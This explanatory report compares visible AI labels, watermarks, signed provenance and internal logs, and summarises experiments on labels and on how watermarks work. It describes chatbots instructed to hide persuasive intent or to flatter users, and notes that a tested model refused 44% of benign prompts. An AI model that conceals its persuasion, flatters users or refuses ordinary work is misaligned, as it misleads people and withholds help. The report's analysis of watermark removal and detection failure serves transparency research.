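# Layered transparency for AI systems: visible disclosure, markers, signed provenance and internal logs compared

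## What are the four layers, and what does each one tell you?

Layered transparency means using several methods at once to reveal an AI system's part in a piece of content or an action. Organisations that make or use AI can use four methods: a notice that people can see or hear, a machine-readable signal in the output, a signed record of origin attached to the file, and the system operator's internal logs. Most of the techniques are older than generative AI. Photographers and news agencies have long stored descriptive data inside image files, and rights holders used hidden watermarks against piracy. Interest grew when AI systems began to produce images, speech, video and text that people struggle to tell from human work. Lawmakers in the European Union, China, South Korea and California have since written laws requiring organisations to label or mark such output.

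People usually combine methods because each one fails on its own. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a set of commitments that AI companies can sign, is based on the premise that no single marking technique suffices for most content that can spread online. Signatories therefore agree to apply at least two machine-readable techniques to images, audio and video. But combining layers also adds different kinds of evidence, because each layer concerns something different and depends on trusting different people.

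### A flooded street

Suppose a city's press office wants to warn residents about flood risk. It asks an image generator for a picture of a well-known street under a metre of water and publishes the result on the city's website, with the caption "Illustration made with AI" and a small "AI" icon in the lower corner. Visitors to the site don't see that the generator's software also embedded a watermark in the pixels, attached a signed record to the file stating that an AI model made the image, and added an entry to the log of the company behind the generator. A few days later it rains heavily, and someone takes a screenshot of the picture, crops out the corner with the icon, and posts the rest as a news photograph of the flood.

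The street is invented, but the problem is familiar. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026) describes a similar AI image. A social network can verify the image until somebody crops it and saves it again without its credentials. After that, the network can at best report that it can't verify the source.

The caption and the icon are forms of visible disclosure, which covers any notice of AI involvement that a person can see or hear. Other examples are a spoken disclaimer before a synthetic voice recording and a chatbot's notice that the user is talking to a machine. This layer shows whether anyone is telling a particular person that AI is involved. The press office tells visitors to the city's website, but nobody tells the people who see the cropped copy, and nothing in the copy shows them that a notice is missing. A great advantage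 of visible disclosure is that it needs no software. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft, points out that it is also easy to remove and to forge.

A marker is an unsigned signal meant to let software recognise content as the output of a marked system. The main kind is the watermark, a pattern woven into the pixels, sound or word choices of an output. Finding it requires a detector, a program that checks content for the pattern and often gives a confidence score. Detectors are generally specific to one watermarking technique, so one built for a company's pattern will not find a competitor's different pattern. An image watermark may well survive a screenshot or crop because it is in the pixels themselves, but it may not. A detector can also produce a false positive, which is a report of AI origin for content that has none, such as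 a resident's genuine photograph of a flood.

A simpler kind of marker is a tag in the metadata of an image, audio or video file. Metadata is information stored alongside the content, such as the date or the camera model. A generator can write "computer-generated" into one of these fields, and ordinary software can read it, but ordinary software can also delete it. Fritz adds that a malicious person can put the same tag on a real photograph to discredit it.

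Signed provenance is the answer to that weakness, at least in part. It is a record of a file's origin and edits, sealed so that later changes show. Two pieces of cryptography do the work:

- A hash is a short code computed from data. An exact hash changes if even one bit of the data changes.
- A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a record with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the record has changed or if someone else's key produced the signature.

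In the example, the generator's software computes a hash of the finished picture, puts it in a record with a statement that an AI model made the image, and signs the record. A checking program later recomputes the hash from the file, compares the two hashes, and then verifies the signature. The dominant open standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its signed package of statements is called a manifest. Signed provenance tells you who vouches for the file's history and whether the file has changed since it was signed. On the city's website, the generator's company vouches for the file's history, and the file has not changed.

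If someone crops the picture but leaves the old manifest in place, the hashes no longer match and the checking program reports the change. A screenshot, however, is a new file that never had a manifest, so the program has nothing to compare. Young and colleagues classify a missing manifest with no other evidence as "indeterminate".

An internal log is a record, kept by the organisation that runs an AI system, of what the system received, did or produced. It is that organisation's own account of what happened. The company's log might hold the press office's request, the time and a copy of the picture, and the press office might have its own record of who approved the illustration. Cropping or screenshotting the picture does not change either record, but a newspaper that receives the supposed photograph cannot see them without the owner's help. Logs also cover actions that the other layers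 do not. If an AI system sends emails or changes database entries, there may be no picture or recording to mark, and the log may be the only trace of what it did.

| Layer | Who makes the statement | Who can read it | Where it sits | Typical failure | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disclosure | Usually the publisher, here the press office | Anyone who sees or hears it | On or beside the content | Someone crops it out, or pastes a false one onto other content | Nobody labelled this copy, or somebody removed the label |
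| Marker | The company behind the AI system; for a plain tag, anyone who can edit the file | For a watermark, whoever has the matching detector; for a tag, anyone | Watermark: in the pixels, sound or words. Tag: in the metadata | Editing weakens the pattern; someone deletes or fakes the tag | The system did not mark its output, the mark did not survive, the detector was the wrong one, or no AI was involved |
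| Signed provenance | The signer: an AI company, a camera maker, a publisher | Anyone with checking software | Attached to the file, sometimes with a copy in an online store | A screenshot or an upload strips it; the signer seals a false statement | Nothing definite: many files never had a record, and others lost theirs |
| Internal log | The organisation that ran the system | That organisation and whomever it admits | On its own servers | The operator records too little, deletes entries or withholds them | The operator kept no record, the search missed it, or another system did the work |

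The available layers depend on the medium. Plain text, such as a chat message, has no container for metadata, so a manifest cannot travel with it. If the press office had an AI system write a two-line flood warning, a watermark would hardly help either, because the European Commission puts the lower limit for even basic reliability at about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). For that warning, only the visible notice and the logs remain.

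### Origin is not truth

All four layers describe how something was produced, not whether it is accurate. Much confusion about AI labels comes from treating these as the same thing.

The flooded street example shows that an image's origin doesn't determine whether it is accurate. The street may really have flooded that week, to about the depth in the illustration, in which case the synthetic picture would be roughly right about the water. Someone could also post an authentic photograph of a flood ten years ago in another city, with a valid signature from the camera, and caption it as today's news. The file would pass a check of its origin, but the post would still deceive everyone who believed the caption.

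The sources agree that neither a label nor a signed manifest is proof that content can be trusted. Under the Commission's code, deployers (the EU AI Act's word for those who use an AI system professionally, as the press office does) accept that a label is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. Young and colleagues write that a valid manifest does not prove the content is true, and that how much to believe depends on how far one trusts the signer. Fritz adds that the C2PA standard does not require anyone to verify the statements that go into a manifest, so a strong signature can be attached to a false statement. Even about origin, then, a signature establishes who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is correct.

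The second half of the distinction concerns missing signals. A missing signal does not show human origin, since not all generators mark their output. Even for those that do, the last column of the table lists several other reasons a mark may be missing. Some involve no bad intent. For example, social media sites have often removed metadata on upload to reduce file size or protect privacy. A missing signal can still shift the odds somewhat, depending on how many systems mark their output and how often the marks survive.

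Fritz also records a worry that once some synthetic pictures carry labels, viewers may start to treat the lack of a label as a sign that a picture is genuine. This is sometimes called the "implied truth effect", and it would make viewers more likely to believe the cropped flood picture.

### Words that policy texts use loosely

Bills and company policies use the same words as the technical literature, but with different meanings. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU, 43 of them bills or laws. The collection ends in January 2025 and most of the bills never passed, so it is better evidence of how legislators use these words than of what the law now requires.

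"Watermark" is the term used least consistently. Depending on the document, it can mean a hidden pattern, a visible logo, either of these, a hidden pattern or metadata, or any method of tracing content. Five of the bills use the word without defining it. A Pennsylvania bill defines it as a mark placed on an AI-generated image and requires the mark to cover 30% of the content at no less than 50% opacity, so it must be visible. The European Commission's glossary defines a watermark as imperceptible. A company could therefore satisfy either text and fail the other with the same image. In this report, "watermark" on its own means a hidden pattern, and a visible logo counts as visible disclosure.

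"Manifest" has two nearly opposite meanings. California's AI transparency law distinguishes a "manifest" disclosure, which a person can easily perceive, from a "latent" one, which is present but not manifest. A C2PA manifest is data that people can see only with software, so it is latent in California's terms. "Disclosure" is also ambiguous. Fábrega and colleagues, like many of their documents, use it for both visible and invisible signals, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reserves it for the notice that an individual sees and uses "marking" for signals that serve detection. DLA Piper's usage is more helpful, because a signal that only software can read does not inform anyone by itself.

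A fingerprint is a code computed from the content and designed to stay similar after small edits. The company behind the generator could compute one from the flood picture and store it without adding anything to the picture itself. When the cropped copy turns up, the company computes a second code from the copy and looks for a close match in its store. As IPTC (2026), the standards body for news metadata, notes in its reading of the EU code, fingerprinting and logging both need a registry database, so fingerprints belong with the logs. A match is not proof, because two different pictures can produce the same code, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review any possible match.

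Fritz mostly uses the word in another sense, for the statistical traces that an AI model leaves in its output without anyone planting them. "Detector" is therefore ambiguous. A watermark detector looks for a deliberately planted pattern, whereas a forensic detector estimates from unintended traces whether AI made the content, and needs no prior marking. When a news report says "a detector" flagged the flood picture, the reader needs to know which kind it was. NIST, the US standards institute, treats testing of the two separately, and the European Commission did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements when it published its code. Forensic detection can help when every mark is gone, but it is not one of the four layers because it is an outsider's inference about the content, not a statement by anyone involved in making it.

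In the EU code, "logging" means storing outputs word for word so that someone can look them up later. The code expressly creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. In ordinary technical use the term is broader, and an internal log can also include prompts, the system's actions and approvals by the people in charge.

Even the term "AI-generated" has no settled definition. Seventeen of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues studied cover content in which AI played any part. Read literally, those bills cover a press release run through a modern spelling checker, and the resident's genuine photograph of the flood if the phone used AI to adjust the picture's brightness.

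## What does a visible disclosure achieve?

People who notice a visible disclosure usually learn that AI was involved, and many become a little more doubtful of the content. The content often still influences them. Most of the evidence comes from online experiments that compare people who see content with a disclosure to people who see the same content without one.

Visible disclosures come in three kinds, which researchers have mostly studied separately:

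- A chatbot notice, with which an operator tells users that they are talking to a machine.
- A content label, which a publisher or platform attaches to a particular picture, recording or text. The press office's "AI" icon on the flooded street is one.
- An author's statement, in which a person or organisation admits to having used AI for a piece of work. An example is a professor who tells students that AI helped to grade their essays.

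The same words can have different effects in each case. Chatbot users usually already know that they are talking to a machine, but someone scrolling past a picture of a flood may not know where it came from. An author's statement also invites readers to judge the author, who could have stayed silent.

### From label to judgement

A content label works only if somebody applies it, a website or app displays it, and a viewer notices it, understands it and changes a judgement because of it.

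Platforms mostly rely on uploaders to disclose synthetic content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues reviewed the rules of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, and found that all five required users to disclose realistic synthetic content. The law also requires some publishers to label content. But participants in the study's focus groups pointed out that a person who wants to deceive has no reason to comply. Honest creators may hesitate too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platform labelling under EU law, cites research in which labelled posts got less engagement, and notes that this could discourage people from disclosing.

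Labels are often lost at the display step, as the flooded street's caption and icon were. A platform that relies on metadata to decide what to label may also fail to label a screenshot, even when the uploader was honest.

In experiments, nearly everyone notices the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed some participants an "AI-generated" card before a chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them later recalled the label. However, 29.5% of participants who saw no label also remembered one, so recall probably overstates how many people noticed it. People notice labels less in ordinary feeds. Many participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

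Wording matters most for understanding. Earlier research summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people correctly connect "AI generated" with AI, but take "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Meta first labelled pictures "Made with AI", then hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info" after users complained that the label was falsely flagging their images.

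The European Commission tested its design before publishing three optional icons in June 2026. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that variants with an explicit word, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity in user tests in several member states, but it does not give the size of the difference. The tests covered only noticing and understanding, so they do not show that viewers will believe a labelled picture less. Under the code, people must be able to recognise the icon at first exposure without clicking anything, and it should normally sit inside the content itself. Audio-only content needs a spoken disclaimer.

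One icon is for fully AI-generated content, another is for AI-modified content, and the third is a basic icon that publishers supplement with an interactive second layer of information. The marketing news site PPC Land, in *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), describes "fully AI-generated" as content that AI created entirely, without human editorial control, and "partially AI-modified" as existing human-made content that someone altered with AI. The press office asked a generator for the whole picture, so the "fully" icon seems to fit, although the lack of "editorial control" is arguable if an employee chose and approved the result. If the office had photographed the street itself and used AI to add the water, the picture would count as modified. The flood would be unreal in both pictures, and a viewer could not tell from either icon which parts of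 the scene are real.

### Belief and sharing

Labels modestly lower belief in misleading AI images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. On average, the labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

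The wording of the label affected how much it lowered belief. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process-based labels, which describe how the content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34.

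The plain AI label barely changed people's stated willingness to share. The change was 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. People may share a picture because it is entertaining or concerns them personally, whatever they believe about it. Participants were also only answering a survey question, and nobody observed what they would do on a real platform.

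Every image in those experiments was both synthetic and misleading, so a participant who distrusted anything with a label would have looked well informed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to detect this. They showed news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, covering all four combinations of true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw accurate labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

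| Post | Correct judgements in the groups that saw labels, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | More |
| True claim, AI-made image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable difference |

Participants seem to have read the label as a judgement on whether the claim was true. Even the benefit was small. They recognised false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image carried a label and 82.1% when it did not. Across all posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though that difference was tiny and only just statistically significant. The lower belief in true claims should be read with some caution, because the researchers found too few real examples and made most of that category by rewriting the captions of false posts. The finding is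 still awkward for the press office, because residents may doubt a true flood warning if its illustration carries an AI label.

Studies of other media also find that labels affect how people judge the content more than their resulting attitudes or intentions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on texts about a policy. Readers found the labelled texts less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but their support for it did not change significantly. In *From AI labels to trust*, a study of AI-made videos, a label made the videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or the intention to share.

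### What happens to unlabelled items

The implied truth effect first came up in research on fact-checking. Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false stories carried a warning, people trusted stories without one more, apparently assuming that those had been checked and passed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of this work that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A platform therefore may not be able to remove the effect by explaining its policy on a help page.

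The implied truth effect replicates only in part for AI labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. This fits the effect and is worrying, since genuine photographs with misleading captions are still a common form of misinformation. But belief in true claims with ordinary photographs did not rise, as it should have if a missing label makes any post more credible. The researchers suggest that labels may instead draw attention to the dangers of AI and away from older kinds of deception. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines and found no effect on unlabelled ones. In other experiments, warnings about AI content reduced trust in both true and false material.

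However, readers interpret a label, or the lack of one, by comparison with the other items on the page. The EEG paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

### Whether labelled messages persuade less

People can find an argument convincing even when they know an AI wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved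 opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This shift differed by 0.11 points between participants who saw the AI label and those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although almost everyone believed the label.

The experiment dates from 2024 and used little-discussed policies on which people hold weak views. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and the word "expert" may have made the AI seem more authoritative. A bare "AI-generated" tag on a cruder message might have a larger effect.

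Chatbot notices have done no better. In July 2026 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw the EU-style AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably made little difference because 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including those without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that their result does not settle whether labels help in feeds, where people may not know what they are looking at.

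A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade. The shift in this group was only 6.3 points. Its members also thought worse of the campaign's methods, which gives campaigns a reason not to volunteer such information.

Notices that describe what a chatbot is trying to do may lower users' trust in it without reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything measured. Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong, lowered trust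 in it by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but users remained just as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to apologise.

The British participants could read exactly what the chatbot would argue and how, while the banners about flattery described a general tendency that users could easily assume applied to other people. Ibrahim and colleagues also suspect that flattery works by making users feel understood, and none of their banners reduced that feeling. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which explanation is right.

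Some studies do find that people are less persuaded when they know a message comes from an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, talking with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, especially among people who thought they were talking to a human. In both cases the AI was arguing against a falsehood, so knowing it was an AI weakened a message worth accepting.

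### Deepfake warnings that viewers believe

Disclosure should work best when it explicitly warns that a video is fake, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the second, participants watched a fictional local official appear to admit to taking a bribe. The video was either a deepfake or a real recording of an actor. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. The table gives the share of participants who judged the official guilty because of the video.

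| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The share was 10.4% among people who saw a version in which background noise hid the confession. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the individual percentages are rough, but the other two experiments gave similar results.

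Some people relied on the video even though they believed the warning, so disbelief does not explain its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky found that, of the 47 people who had read either warning before the deepfake and then said that the video was fake, 44.7% still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. In the other two experiments, the figures were 53.8% and 50.0%.

The main objection is that the official was an invented character, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which he really had taken the bribe, much as a film audience accepts that a character is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) had the accusation come from a witness, who claimed to have seen a politician drive away from a crash. In two experiments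 with 1,250 people each, a warning again reduced the deepfake's influence without removing it. Even a warning combined with a voiceover about the witness's past fraud convictions cut the effect only by about half. But this scenario was fictional too, so the objection still applies to some extent.

Spearing and colleagues connect the result to a well-known finding about corrections. When people learn that part of an account is false and get nothing to replace it, they tend to keep using the false part because it completes the story. If this explains the result, a label would work better alongside an account of what really happened. Participants also saw a warning that the content was probably false, alone on the screen for at least five seconds. A small icon in the corner of a picture is a much weaker signal, and real viewers may miss it.

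In the bribery experiment, the general warning lowered people's belief in the official's guilt, even when the recording was real, without making them more likely to think that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they may simply spread distrust of video.

### The price of admitting it

Disclosing the use of AI tends to reduce trust in whoever discloses it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examined this effect across many kinds of work, from analysis to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Familiarity with AI did not prevent the loss of trust. *LLM or Human?*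 (2026), which reviews this research, reports that it included 13 experiments and that trust fell less among people with a favourable view of AI. It attributes the loss to a sense that the work is less legitimate.

In journalism, the penalty partly reflects a misunderstanding. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, regardless of whether they were true or whether a person or AI had written them. Readers apparently assumed that AI had produced the whole text without supervision. In other work, naming a news article's sources reduced the loss of trust. The size of the effect for news in general is hard to estimate. The systematic review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* found ten studies of disclosure in journalism, but several changed both the disclosure and the stated author, so their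 results do not separate the effects of the two.

Not disclosing AI use also has risks. Schilke and Reimann's findings, described in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, suggest that people lose even more trust if someone else later exposes their use of AI than if they disclose it themselves. Viewers may also suspect that an unlabelled image is synthetic. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* tested calls to action with and without synthetic pictures of floods, wildfires and hurricanes, and reports that support fell when people suspected the pictures were AI-generated. A press office that publishes a realistic synthetic image of a flood could therefore lose some of its audience's support even without a label. An obviously drawn illustration or a dated photograph of an earlier flood might work better.

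### Honest users, cropped labels and forged ones

These disadvantages affect people who disclose, while anyone who wants to deceive can leave the label off or crop it out. Partly for this reason, *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, rated visible labels and audible warnings low. It rated hidden markers somewhat higher, but only when used with good detection tools.

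A forged "AI" icon can discredit a genuine photograph. Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar effect with video. When they falsely described a real recording as a deepfake, the share of viewers who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In their third experiment, which used a different video, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, so the size of the effect seems to vary a good deal.

Labels are still useful because many people who publish synthetic content are not trying to deceive anyone. A council or newspaper that wants to be open about using such content needs a recognised way to do so. Once most reputable publishers label their synthetic pictures, readers can expect the same of each publisher and ask for an explanation when a label is missing. Short survey experiments cannot test whether this norm will form, but 75.7% of the participants who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues'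 survey wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. A process-based label also serves its basic purpose if people learn from it how a picture was made, even if they then share the picture. The weak effects on persuasion and sharing are therefore a reason not to rely on labels against misinformation, which is a separate purpose.

More labels are not necessarily better. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice president of public policy for Europe, warns against "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" that overwhelm people. He offers no evidence, and Meta has an obvious interest in fewer requirements. But Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, who do not share that interest, had warned of information overload two years earlier. Meta has itself added to the variety, with "Imagined with AI" on some pictures from its own tools and "AI Info" on pictures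 that it identifies by other signals. Standard wording across platforms would reduce this variety but not the number of labels, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found signs that users want a label on every AI-generated image.

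## How do hidden markers work, and how reliable are they?

A good watermark survives many routine changes to a file, and false positives can be very rare if the content is long enough and the detector applies a strict rule. But a determined person can often remove a watermark, and many AI systems do not apply one.

### Plain metadata tags

The simplest marker is a metadata tag. A program can check for it by reading one field in the file, without a secret key or statistical analysis. One company's software can also read another company's tag. Meta, for example, uses other companies' metadata as well as watermarks to decide which posts to label.

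A tag is easy to read, but just as easy to delete or fake, because nothing ties it to the pixels or the sound. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) therefore argue that a marker meant to resist removal has to be in the content itself.

Tags work best where nobody has a reason to tamper with them. The press office could use them to find all the synthetic pictures in its own archive years later. A tag on a stranger's upload shows only that some person or program added it.

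### The green-list method for text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one. Often several words would do equally well, such as "heavy", "severe" or "intense" to describe rain in a flood warning. A text watermark uses this freedom to leave a pattern in the choice of words.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known method. Before each token, the software does the following:

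1. It computes a hash of the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The random numbers split the whole vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a "green" half and a "red" half.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the model's scores for green tokens, and then draws the next token as usual.

The split changes with every new token, so no word is green throughout a text. If the company keeps the splitting rule secret, a reader sees only ordinary words. The detector needs the text and the rule but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts how many tokens are green. A person who does not know the rule will pick green tokens about half the time, as if by tossing a coin. The detector therefore computes

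z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. T/2 is the number of green tokens to expect in unmarked text, and √(T/4) is the standard deviation of that number. A z of 2 means that the text has two standard deviations more green tokens than expected.

Suppose a 200-token flood warning contains 130 green tokens. Unmarked text would have about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. A 40-token warning with 26 green tokens has the same green share, 65%, but its z is about 1.9, which unmarked text would reach about 3 times in 100. At a 65% share, a text needs about 180 tokens before z reaches 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use in their examples.

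These figures give the chance that unmarked text would score so high, not the chance that a particular text is unmarked. If a university checked 90,000 essays that students had written themselves, it should expect about one to score 4.2 or more and about 2,700 to score 1.9 or more. Susser and colleagues worry that a professor who sees a middling probability will treat it as proof of cheating.

The formula is also an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it produces more false positives than it should. For the 40-token warning, counting every possible combination of green and red gives about 4 in 100 instead of 3. Repetition can cause larger errors. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", every "Barack Obama" in a human-written biography adds another green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

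A larger bonus makes the mark easier to detect in short texts. In a 36-token example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary was green. The text had 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of unmarked text having that many is about 6 in 100 trillion. With half the vocabulary green, they detected 98.4% of about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each, at a threshold of 4. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, often passages the model had memorised from human writing.

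### Where the words leave no choice

Predictable text is a problem for every watermark of this kind. Android Authority gives an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only accurate next word is "Mathematica", so the software cannot leave a pattern there without introducing a mistake. Computer code has the same problem because it often has to be exact. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) finds only eight places in a 55-word sample paragraph where another word would have worked.

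Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a communications team could add an AI watermark to its own press release by asking Claude to tidy or translate it. When Claude proofreads a text, only its corrections carry the watermark, so the signal in a lightly corrected press release should be very weak. The risk is greater with translation because Claude writes every word, and a detector may well find the watermark even though a person drafted the original. The result would be correct, since AI wrote those words, but a reader could wrongly conclude that AI also supplied the content.

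### How SynthID marks text

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID as a tournament between possible next words. The method does not change the model's probabilities. Google has used it on text from its Gemini models since 2024, and Anthropic applies a version of it to Claude models released after 2 August 2026.

Suppose the model has written "Residents should expect" and the software draws four candidates for the next word from the model's ordinary probabilities: "heavy", "severe", "heavy" again, and "intense". The software then uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each word a random-looking score of 0 or 1. In the first round, "severe" scores 1 and the other words score 0. "Severe" beats the first "heavy", while the second "heavy" ties with "intense" and wins a random tie-break. In the second round, new scores give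 "heavy" 1 and "severe" 0, so the software writes "heavy".

The detector recomputes the score of each word in a text. Words that won tournaments score higher on average than words chosen without the key. As with the green-list method, the evidence grows with the length of the text, and there is no signal where all the candidates are the same word.

The green-list bonus makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities. A SynthID tournament draws all its candidates from those probabilities, and if the candidates compete in pairs, each word keeps its original chance of selection when averaged over all possible keys. With any one key, however, the tournament favours the same words every time the same run of tokens precedes them. SynthID therefore leaves the next word unmarked when that run has already occurred.

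Without the key, it is hard to tell even whether a model marks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sent thousands of prompts to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked. Ten versions of a published test failed to detect a mark. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable's text but none in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some kinds more than others, which made the result inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unwatermarked open model also showed a pattern of similar size. Anthropic later began marking the two comparison models, and one of them then developed the same pattern with no refusals. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but it also shows that an outside test that finds no mark is poor evidence that a model is unmarked.

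### Images, audio and video

Pictures and recordings have far more room for a hidden pattern, because small changes to millions of pixels or sound samples can escape notice. Most recent methods use two neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a picture and a string of bits, called the payload, and returns a picture that looks almost the same. The training software then damages the picture, for instance by compressing or resizing it, and the decoder tries to recover the bits. Training rewards correct bits and penalises visible changes, so the encoder learns to add faint patterns that tend to survive the damage. Other methods build the pattern into the generator, so that every picture it produces is marked.

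A payload can identify the company behind the generator or point to a stored manifest. It can also identify the user's account, and Susser and colleagues warn that companies could use such payloads for surveillance.

Developers have to balance the size of the payload, the visibility of the pattern and its robustness. More bits leave fewer pixels for each bit, and a stronger pattern usually survives more but is easier to see. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) measures this balance in a benchmark. The researchers work for a provenance software company, but it made none of the methods they tested.

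The watermark part of the benchmark covers 12 methods, several at different strengths. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked 85 images, 46 audio clips and six video clips, applied routine changes such as compression and cropping, and then tried to read the payloads. The table shows results for PixelSeal, a 256-bit method, after JPEG compression at a common setting. The visibility score estimates how noticeable the difference is when a viewer flips between the original and the marked picture.

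| PixelSeal strength | Bits recovered | Images with all 256 bits correct | Visibility score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.7% | 2.4% | 0.016 |
| 0.15 | 98.8% | 31.8% | 0.024 |
| 0.2 (default) | 99.8% | 76.5% | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 87.1% | 0.051 |

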